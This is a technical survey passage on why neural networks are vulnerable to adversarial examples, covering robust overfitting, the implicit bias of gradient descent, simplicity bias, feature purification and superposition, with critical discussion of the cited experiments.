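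The extra examples don't need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split a network's errors under attack into ordinary errors and answers that change when the input does. Measuring these changes requires no labels, and training on unlabelled images to reduce them improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in some simple models extra data at first widens the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard classifiers.

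### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually run standard training for as long as they can, because test accuracy rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that running adversarial training for too long makes a network worse at classifying attacked test images. Its error rate on these images reaches a minimum, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and then rises while its error rate on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting.

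| Test set and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training at the best moment made the original method of Mądry and colleagues about as good as TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better (43.2% error compared with 43.4%). Changing the size of the network did not prevent robust overfitting. Of the other remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra unlabelled data sometimes did better than early stopping.

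Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace the problem to hard examples, which include mislabelled and atypical images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training. After the learning rate dropped, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on test images fell as it began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images. Its accuracy on the 10,000 easiest did not change. Larger training budgets increased both the late fitting and the fall in test accuracy.

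Lee and colleagues argue that hard examples lie close to the decision boundary, where an attack of a given size raises the loss most. When they removed these examples late in training, robust accuracy rose, and the gain was larger than the gain in clean accuracy under standard training. They recommend keeping hard examples but training the network to be less certain of their labels.

The removal experiment is good evidence that hard examples do harm. The evidence that the network memorises them is weaker, because it comes from the timing of the two curves. Lee and colleagues did not report a leave-one-out test, which would show whether the network could have learned those labels from other images.

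### Why memorised noise is probably not the main cause

Memorised labelling errors could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on the same images, but not why they transfer between networks trained on separate images, since an error in one set is absent from the other. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. It was much weaker than between networks that shared their training images, so some of the vulnerability may well depend on the particular training sample.

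Memorised noise also cannot explain the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. If the perturbations had exploited only memorised exceptions, a new network trained on the perturbed images would have learned nothing about ordinary images.

Networks can also be vulnerable when every label is right, as in the concentric-spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, although a shortage of data may be a cause there. For real images, Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. The experiment with human labels supports them, because raising the share of ordinary labelling mistakes to 9% did not make CIFAR-10 networks much easier to fool, as it should have if those mistakes were the main cause.

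Robust overfitting gives a rough idea of how much memorisation matters. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had lost about 8 points of robust accuracy by the end of adversarial training, but it still classified almost half of the attacked images correctly. A network with standard training classifies practically none correctly under the same limit on the size of the input changes.

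## Why training finds a fragile solution when a robust one exists

Many different networks can fit the same training set, some robust and some fragile, and the training method determines which one results. Several groups have proved, for small networks and artificial data, that ordinary training reaches a fragile network even when a robust one exists, the labels are correct and there are plenty of examples.

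### Which solution gradient descent favours

Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them by a small step that lowers the loss. When many settings fit the data, it tends to reach some of them rather than others, a tendency researchers call implicit bias. They first studied it to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data, and most regarded it as helpful.

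For some networks, the bias has a precise form. Take a two-layer ReLU network $N_\theta$ that chooses between the labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ by the sign of its score. Suppose gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings its loss close to zero. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the parameters then keep growing, but in a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution of

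$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i .$$

Training thus tends towards the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier, small weights put the boundary far from the examples, so this preference makes the classifier robust. But Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the same preference can make a neural network fragile.

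Their simplest example has $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions. With $d=10{,}000$, input $i$ has the value 100 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Half the inputs have the label $+1$ and half $-1$. Two networks, each with one neuron per input, both give every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

| | Larger parameters | Smaller parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron computes | ReLU(0.02 × its own value − 1) | ReLU(0.01 × its own value) |
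| Neuron's output on its own example | 1 | 1 |
| Value before the ReLU on other examples | −1 | 0 |
| Change that flips the answer | more than 50 | 2.83 is enough |

In the network with larger parameters, the constant −1 keeps each of the other neurons switched off unless its input value rises by 50. In the other network, a small increase is enough to switch them on. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 values that belong to the opposite class. Each of those neurons then contributes only 0.0004, but together they contribute 2 and move the score from 1 to −1. Goodfellow and colleagues described this build-up of many small changes, and here the preference for small parameters makes it possible.

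Vardi and colleagues proved that every solution of this kind is fragile if the training inputs are few enough and nearly perpendicular to one another. In their experiments, the fragility appeared even with far more examples than the proof allows, and networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. The researchers attacked only training examples, and the labels were random, so the networks had to memorise them.

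### A theorem about clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations. In their model, the data form $k$ clusters with centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, each of length $\sqrt d$. An input is a randomly chosen centre plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each of its $d$ values. All inputs from cluster $j$ have the same correct label $y_j$, and each label covers at least a share $c$ of the clusters. The centres must be nearly perpendicular and not too numerous:

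$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\le\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

The training set has at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster, though not astronomically many. If $d$ is large enough, the following holds with high probability for a two-layer ReLU network of any width that satisfies the first-order conditions above:

- It misclassifies at most a share $\epsilon$ of new inputs, where $\epsilon$ can be very small.
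- There is a single vector $z$, a positive multiple of $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, such that replacing $x$ by $x-yz$ changes the network's answer on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new inputs. The length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$.

Yet a robust network exists, with one detector per cluster. The detector for cluster $j$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\mu_j\cdot x/d-2)$ and stays off for inputs from other clusters. Only a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$ can change the network's answer.

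An example with a million dimensions and 400 perpendicular centres, half for each label, shows the size of the gap. Each centre has length 1,000, and with $\sigma=0.001$ a typical input is only about 1 away from its centre. The theorem then requires about 76,000 training examples. A network of separate detectors withstands changes of up to about 500, well above the guaranteed 125. The theorem doesn't give the exact figure for a trained network, but a linear classifier with the weights $\sum_j y_j\mu_j/d$ shows why it is small. It gives each centre a score of 1 on the correct side, and a change of $\sqrt{d/k}=50$ along its weights brings that score to zero. This change moves the input slightly away from all 200 centres of its own class and slightly towards the 200 others. Nearly all of these shifts would have no effect on the separate detectors. Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU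 networks, although not linear, respond to all the clusters at once in much the same way.

The data do not make this fragility inevitable. If the noise is weak, as in this example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also robust. But the fragile direction comes from the data, and Ilyas and colleagues would call it a useful, non-robust feature. Training is therefore not the only cause, as their robustified images also suggest.

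The theorem also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since $z$ depends on the clusters and not on the particular network. But it implies that the same $z$ should fool every network trained on such data, whereas attacks on real networks transfer only partly.

### Neurons that learn an average

The theorem describes the end of an infinitely long training run, but not what the individual neurons learn. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent with ordinary finite steps on similar data. They proved that the weights of each neuron come to point along the sum of all the cluster centres in one class. The network then behaves like

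$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j:\,y_j=+1}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j:\,y_j=-1}\mu_j\cdot x\Big),$$

which classifies almost every clean input correctly but has almost no robust accuracy once the budget is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. They call this feature averaging.

Training can find a robust solution when the labels are more detailed. Li and colleagues proved that if each training example is labelled with its cluster, and the network learns to tell all $k$ clusters apart, each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible order of magnitude. A network whose neurons mix their own centre with the class average also fits the detailed labels almost perfectly, but it is fragile. Gradient descent does not converge to that network, so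 here the implicit bias favours robustness.

In one experiment, the ten CIFAR-10 classes were merged into two groups of five. A ResNet18 trained on the original ten labels, with its outputs merged afterwards, was more robust than one trained on the two group labels. Training on the original labels also gave a more robust network when MNIST digits were grouped into odd and even. Another experiment retrained only the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network. With two labels, the weights aligned about equally with all five classes in a group, whereas with ten labels they aligned mostly with one class each.

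Finer labels do not solve the problem, because the standard CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels and fail on every image at 8/255. Feature averaging could still happen within a class, for example by merging different kinds of dog, but these experiments did not test for that.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, got the opposite result by changing the activation function, the operation that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. They replaced the ReLU with

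$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

For inputs of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron that points at the average of 200 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.07 with each of them. With $p=3$, its response to each cluster is therefore 200 times weaker than with a ReLU, while a neuron that points at one centre responds to that centre as strongly as before.

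This changes which way the neurons turn early in training, when their weights are still tiny. An ordinary ReLU neuron turns towards the average of the centres of its class that activate it, because each pulls on it equally. With $p\ge3$, centres that are already close to the neuron in angle pull harder, so it tends to align with one of them.

In the example with 400 clusters, the averaging classifier fails at a perturbation of about 50, and one with separate detectors of the new type fails at about 707. In 2024, Min and Vidal proved this only for classifiers that they wrote down by hand, and conjectured that training would find them. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the conjecture for $p>2$, small initial weights and clusters with little noise. They also proved that no classifier can stay accurate at the larger distance,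 so the trained network is nearly as robust as possible, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. In a test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, only the network with the new activation came close to that limit, while a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the smooth activation function tanh and a linear classifier did not.

The new activation also made small networks more robust on MNIST, both at telling odd from even digits and at naming the digit, with no loss of clean accuracy in the odd–even test. But the neurons did not learn to detect single digits there, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. The proofs do show that gradient descent favours fragile or robust solutions depending on the network's components, so fragility is not inherent to the training rule.

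### Ignoring the more complex features

While feature averaging makes a network depend on too many directions at once, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, describe networks that depend on too few. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One piece is enough if positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

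Shah and colleagues' main artificial dataset has one simple feature and 49 banded ones, and any one of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all of them would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to change many at once. But the trained networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers shuffled all the banded features among the examples, the networks' outputs stayed practically the same, even in a version of the dataset with 249 banded features. A small change to the simple feature was therefore enough to fool the networks, and three different architectures had essentially the same weakness.

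They found the same with images that combined an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 picture. One class showed a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four well-known convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the cars and trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only those pictures. A single perturbation computed to fool one of the networks on many images had 99.3% of its magnitude on the digit.

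Simplicity bias can even reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. When the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and the banded features always did, the networks still followed the simple one and scored about 95%. Adversarial training made networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition of the bias and a proof of it for networks with one hidden layer.

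The experiments are convincing about what these networks ignore, but a simple feature, such as a bold watermark, need not be fragile. Simplicity bias therefore explains why networks rely on shortcuts more directly than it explains why tiny changes fool them. It makes networks vulnerable to tiny changes only if the simplest useful feature is also easy to reverse.

### Small mixtures left in the weights

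Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace fragility to a small part of each neuron's weights. In their model, an input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise:

$$x=Mz+\xi .$$

The columns of $M$ are the patterns, $z$ lists how strongly each pattern is present, and $\xi$ is the noise. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, and most entries of $z$ are zero. The label depends on a weighted sum of these entries, in which every pattern has similar importance.

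Standard training of a two-layer ReLU network finds useful patterns, but each gradient step also adds a little of every pattern to each neuron, because every pattern correlates slightly with the label on average. Each neuron therefore accumulates a faint mixture of all the patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. Ordinary inputs hardly activate this mixture because they contain only a few patterns. With 10,000 patterns, an input of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.01 along an evenly spread mixture. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 along the mixture changes that component by ten times its typical size.

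"Feature Purification: How Adversarial Training Performs Robust Deep Learning" proves that, in a simplified model, a normally trained network has nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost none on adversarial ones, even with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights. A shortage of examples therefore can't be the cause in this model. The network is vulnerable because each neuron learns a small mixture of other features alongside its main ones. These mixtures come from the data and gradient descent rather than the random starting weights, so separately trained networks share them and attacks transfer between networks. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron mostly intact, a process the paper calls feature purification.

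They also compared weights in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, the weights after adversarial training were close in direction to those after standard training, typically with a cosine of at least about 0.8, while both differed greatly from the random starting weights. For ResNet-34, this modest change raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%. The similarity is partly a result of the method, because adversarial training started from the weights produced by standard training. Comparing against networks adversarially trained from scratch would be a harder test, but it would first require matching neurons between the networks.

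### Deeper networks and transformers

The cluster theorems assume that the cluster centres are perpendicular or nearly so, a much neater arrangement than that of the classes in photographs. As stated, the proof of feature averaging for $k$ clusters needs a dimension of the order of $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters, though the effect also appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions. The proofs cover only two-layer networks. The direct measurements in deeper networks come from small image classifiers, so nobody yet knows how much of a large model's fragility comes from implicit bias.

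A bias towards robustness may also act too slowly to have much effect in a training run of realistic length. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary lies at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but the distance remaining after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million. The theorem of Frei and colleagues likewise describes a limit that real training may not come near.

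Researchers have begun to study the implicit bias of attention in transformers. Attention usually computes a score for every token, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) analysed a simplified version in which training adjusts both the scores and the vectors. A token whose vector is slightly more useful than the others gets more weight. Its vector then improves faster, which raises its weight further. In the limit, one token has all the weight, although an equal average over many tokens could have produced the same output.

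Varre and colleagues warn that this puts a disproportionate burden on a single token. If the same happens in a full transformer, an attacker might need to change only that token. But their simplified model has one fixed target and no varying inputs, so the proof covers concentration but not adversarial examples. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) describes related work in which training attention amounts to solving a maximum-margin problem that selects a subset of the tokens.

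Softmax attention may also block one benefit of training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that the dynamics of ordinary gradient descent can make attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the input mattered, harder to manipulate. This benefit often didn't extend to attributions based on softmax attention, but it returned when they used a different form of attention. These results concern explanations of a model's answers and don't establish whether the answers themselves are robust.

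For classification, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* analyses gradient flow in a two-layer transformer without the softmax. With enough data, training the last layer leads to the most robust classifier possible for data in bell-shaped clusters. But this result covers adversarial training, which optimises for robustness directly, so it does not show which solutions standard training tends to find.

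## Concepts that share directions inside a network

The networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's model had enough dimensions to give every pattern its own perpendicular direction, but training mixed the patterns anyway. Real networks often have too few dimensions for this. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet has to tell a thousand classes apart using vectors of 512 numbers, so its directions for different classes can't all be perpendicular. Several researchers have proposed that this crowding makes networks easy to fool.

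### Directions, superposition and interference

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its activation vector $h$. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "is in French" has its own direction in the space of these vectors, and the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

$$h\approx\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i v_i .$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of concept $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. Researchers who study these directions call the concepts "features", a narrower use of the word than in the earlier sections.

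Well-known evidence comes from word vectors in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Stevinson and colleagues add that changing an activation vector along a concept's direction changes the network's output, so the network uses these directions. The hypothesis probably doesn't hold for every concept, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the argument about superposition requires it to hold only for the concepts in question.

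Superposition means that a layer with $d$ dimensions represents $M>d$ concepts, and that later layers can still recover the strength of each one approximately. Only $d$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. The cost is interference. To read out concept $j$, the network projects the activation vector onto $v_j$, which gives

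$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the concept's own strength, and the sum is interference from every other concept that overlaps with it. Most concepts are absent from an ordinary input, so the sum is small enough for a ReLU with a negative constant added to its input to remove. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping concepts, in a combination that no ordinary input contains, until the sum is too large for the ReLU to remove.

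### How much the attacker gains depends on the norm

Suppose a target concept overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. This is possible in 100 dimensions if each of the others has its own axis and the target points equally along all of them. If three of the others are fully present in a picture, they raise the target's readout by 0.3, which a ReLU with a bias of −0.3 would cancel.

An attacker who may change the strength of every concept by $\varepsilon$ can move the readout by $\varepsilon$ through the target's own input. Changing all 101 inputs moves it by

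$$\varepsilon+100\times0.1\,\varepsilon=11\,\varepsilon ,$$

which is 11 times as far. If the budget instead limits the total squared change to $\varepsilon^2$, spreading the change over many inputs leaves little for each. The best the attacker can do is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+100\times0.1^2}=\sqrt2\,\varepsilon ,$$

or about 41% more than by changing the target's own input alone. The same overlaps are therefore a serious weakness under an $\ell_\infty$ budget and a mild one under an $\ell_2$ budget.

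Neither factor carries over directly to photographs. The attacker in this example controls the concepts themselves, but an attacker limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 controls only the pixels, and one faint pattern of pixels may affect many concepts at once.

### Small models with known concepts

Elhage and colleagues studied a model in which every input value stands for one concept and is usually zero. A matrix $W$ compresses the input $x$ into fewer dimensions, and the model then tries to rebuild it:

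$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

The model's arrangement of five concepts in two dimensions depended on how often the concepts occurred. When they occurred often, the model represented the two most important ones with perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with opposite directions for the concepts in each pair. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

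They then attacked larger models of this kind with an $\ell_2$ budget of 10% of the average input length. Gradient descent often failed to find attacks on very sparse inputs because almost all the ReLUs were off. They therefore calculated the best attack on each concept from $W^{T}W$, the table of overlaps, and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of concepts per dimension.

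Overlap between directions probably explains why it did. If $M$ directions spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, an $\ell_2$ attacker can move a linear readout $\sqrt{M/d}$ times as far as without overlap, so the squared error grows in proportion to $M/d$. More data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for sparse inputs even when the data is unlimited. Elhage and colleagues were nevertheless "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

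*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this work with models that represent 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis first increased superposition across 30 models by lowering the share of concepts present in a typical input from 100% to 10%. Vulnerability to an ordinary gradient attack also rose, apart from a dip where the concepts formed opposite pairs. The test inputs became sparser too, which could itself have affected vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should be harder to attack because more of the ReLUs are off, so the comparison would understate the effect of superposition.

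They then changed robustness and measured superposition. Adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs, lowered the number of concepts per dimension. In a pair of models they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one. The robust models were often harder to fool than their number of concepts per dimension predicted, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number.

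Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that the second result occurs because adversarial training makes a model give up its non-robust features, leaving fewer concepts to fit in. He used the same design but multiplied 30 of the 100 inputs by 6 and the other 70, which he called non-robust, by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tested. The standard models dropped none at two of those levels.

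The experiment's set-up almost guarantees this clear result. The attacker had a budget of 10% of the average input length, enough to change an input by roughly 1, while the weak inputs never exceeded 0.2. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training discards weak signals that an attacker can overwhelm. It doesn't test whether those signals are useful for classification in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because the model's task was to rebuild its inputs, not to predict a label.

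### Estimating superposition in a real network

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a trained image classifier, or their directions. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the classifier's activation vectors from a long list of candidate concepts. Only a few of these concepts may be active at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 classifiers for ImageNet, one with standard training and others with adversarial training at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately when the number of active concepts allowed was the same.

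Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more concepts, packed more densely, should be harder to rebuild. They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activation vectors vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the remaining concepts overlapped as much as before. Shi and colleagues also note that the measure has untested confounds.

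In a second experiment, Gorton and Lewis counted how many of the autoencoder's concepts were active. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images altered by PGD. The PGD result fits the theory, because an attack that works through interference should activate many extra concepts. But FGSM, which also fools standard networks, raised the count only to 128. They also give no count for images with random noise, so some of the increase under PGD may be the autoencoder's response to unusual inputs.

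Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a conflicting result. If $p_i$ is candidate concept $i$'s share of all the activity in the autoencoder, their effective number of concepts is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

$F$ is 1000 if a thousand concepts are equally active, and much smaller if a few of them dominate. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons in the layer.

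If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower the effective number of concepts. In small networks, it lowered the number by up to 60% when there were ten classes, but as much as doubled it when there were only two. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide. They suggest that a network becomes robust by adding concepts if it has spare capacity and by dropping them if it doesn't.

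This counts against the simple claim that a network must reduce superposition to become robust. It doesn't refute a weaker claim, because $F$ counts the concepts in use, not how much they overlap, and a sparse autoencoder can split one concept into several. Still, two estimates based on the same tool moved in opposite directions as ResNet18s became more robust, although on different datasets, so at least one is probably a poor guide to superposition.

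### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the last layer of a classifier, where the weights directly give the direction of each class. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into $m<k$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, then scores each class $c$ by projecting the result onto a direction $w_c$. The researchers could check that an attack had not changed the correct label, because a known rule determines it.

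The $\ell_2$ attack that most favours a wrong class $t$ over the correct class $s$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{T}(w_t-w_s).$$

The best attack from one class to another changes the input to each class in proportion to how well that class's direction aligns with the difference between the two class directions. It can therefore change the evidence for classes that seem unrelated to the attack. Suppose class 1 has the direction $(1,0)$ and class 2 has $(0,1)$. If class 3 has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the input to class 3. If class 3 has the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the attack lowers its input by 1.41 for every 1 that it adds to the input for class 2. The best attacks on these two networks differ, even though both networks fit three classes into two dimensions.

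The attacks PGD found nearly matched the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between them was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored about 0. However, the gradient that PGD follows in a linear network is built from differences between class directions, so a close match is almost inevitable, even without superposition.

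Experiments that vary the crowding give better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Adding classes changes the task as well as the crowding, but robustness clearly fell as crowding increased.

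The overlaps also determined whether attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data:

- When the classes' evidence occurred independently, each network arranged its directions differently, and attacks transferred only 5% of the time.
- When the evidence for certain pairs of classes occurred together, the arrangements were somewhat more alike, and 33% of attacks transferred.
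- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% transferred.

Rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change how they overlap, so the best attack stays the same. Real photographs presumably constrain only partly how the directions are arranged, which would fit the finding that attacks transfer only partly between real networks.

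Some evidence suggests that different language models also share overlaps between concepts. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) describes pairs of seemingly unrelated concepts, such as places and programming-language data types, that interfere with each other in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. For some types of concept, words chosen from these interference patterns also steered much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, more effectively than random words did.

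### Vision transformers with an added bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how strongly the altered pixels would push towards each of the eight classes other than the true class and the wrong answer, then compared the prediction with the actual push. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on unaltered images and on images attacked at 2/255.

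| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation, predicted and actual push | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The more the classes overlapped, the better the overlaps predicted the attack. ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend, with a correlation of 0.80 at two dimensions and 0.33 at ten. Their clean accuracy never fell below 94%. The pattern also appeared without a narrow layer. When the researchers increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

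Part of the correlation arises because the network has only two dimensions to work with. There are few ways to move an activation vector from one class to another in two dimensions, and any of them will shift the other classes' scores roughly as expected from the overlaps.

The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. When the average overlap between classes in the last layer fell from 0.61 to 0.12, accuracy under attack hardly changed. The attacks defeated about 80% of the images that the narrowest network had classified correctly, and about 85% for the widest. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity does not explain the networks' fragility, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with clean accuracy. Reducing overlap in the last layer also did not make the network more robust, but overlap may have remained in earlier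 layers, which the experiment did not control.

### Is superposition the main cause?

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition might be "the primary cause" of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain why these examples exist in nearly every network, why they look like noise and why they transfer between networks. It could also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because a network with less superposition can represent fewer concepts. If they are right, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable unless the network is made larger.

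They acknowledge that their evidence can't establish this. Nobody has a way to change superposition throughout a real network without changing anything else, so in ResNet18 they could only change robustness and look for an effect on superposition. Any such effect may only be a by-product of adversarial training.

There is also good evidence that small input changes can fool a network without superposition. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled on MNIST had plenty of dimensions, with 784 pixel values for only ten classes. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures also formed without crowding, so some of the interference in real networks may come from the way they learn. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary, and expect it to matter most where a network's capacity is tight.

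The size of the effect is uncertain too. With 100 concepts spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the $\ell_2$ factor is only $\sqrt5$, about 2.2. A factor of 10 would require 100 concepts per dimension. Gorton and Lewis reply that the damage builds up, because the unwanted activations in one layer become inputs to the next. A factor of $\sqrt2$ in each of eight layers would give a factor of 16 overall, but only if the most damaging change in each layer produced the most damaging change in the next. Their artificial models have a single hidden layer, so they can't show whether this happens.

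Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks and whether it is necessary.

### Could it explain non-robust features?

Superposition and non-robust features may describe the same weakness in different ways, because the data influence which concepts overlap. They seem to be rival explanations because Ilyas and colleagues trace fragility to patterns in the data, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other concepts overlap with it.

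Elhage and colleagues found that their small models used perpendicular directions for concepts that tended to occur together, since those would interfere most often. If there was no room for that, the models placed them side by side. Concepts that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained models to compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. They found that related words formed clusters, and they argue that the usual picture of interference, as something to minimise and filter out, is incomplete for realistic data.

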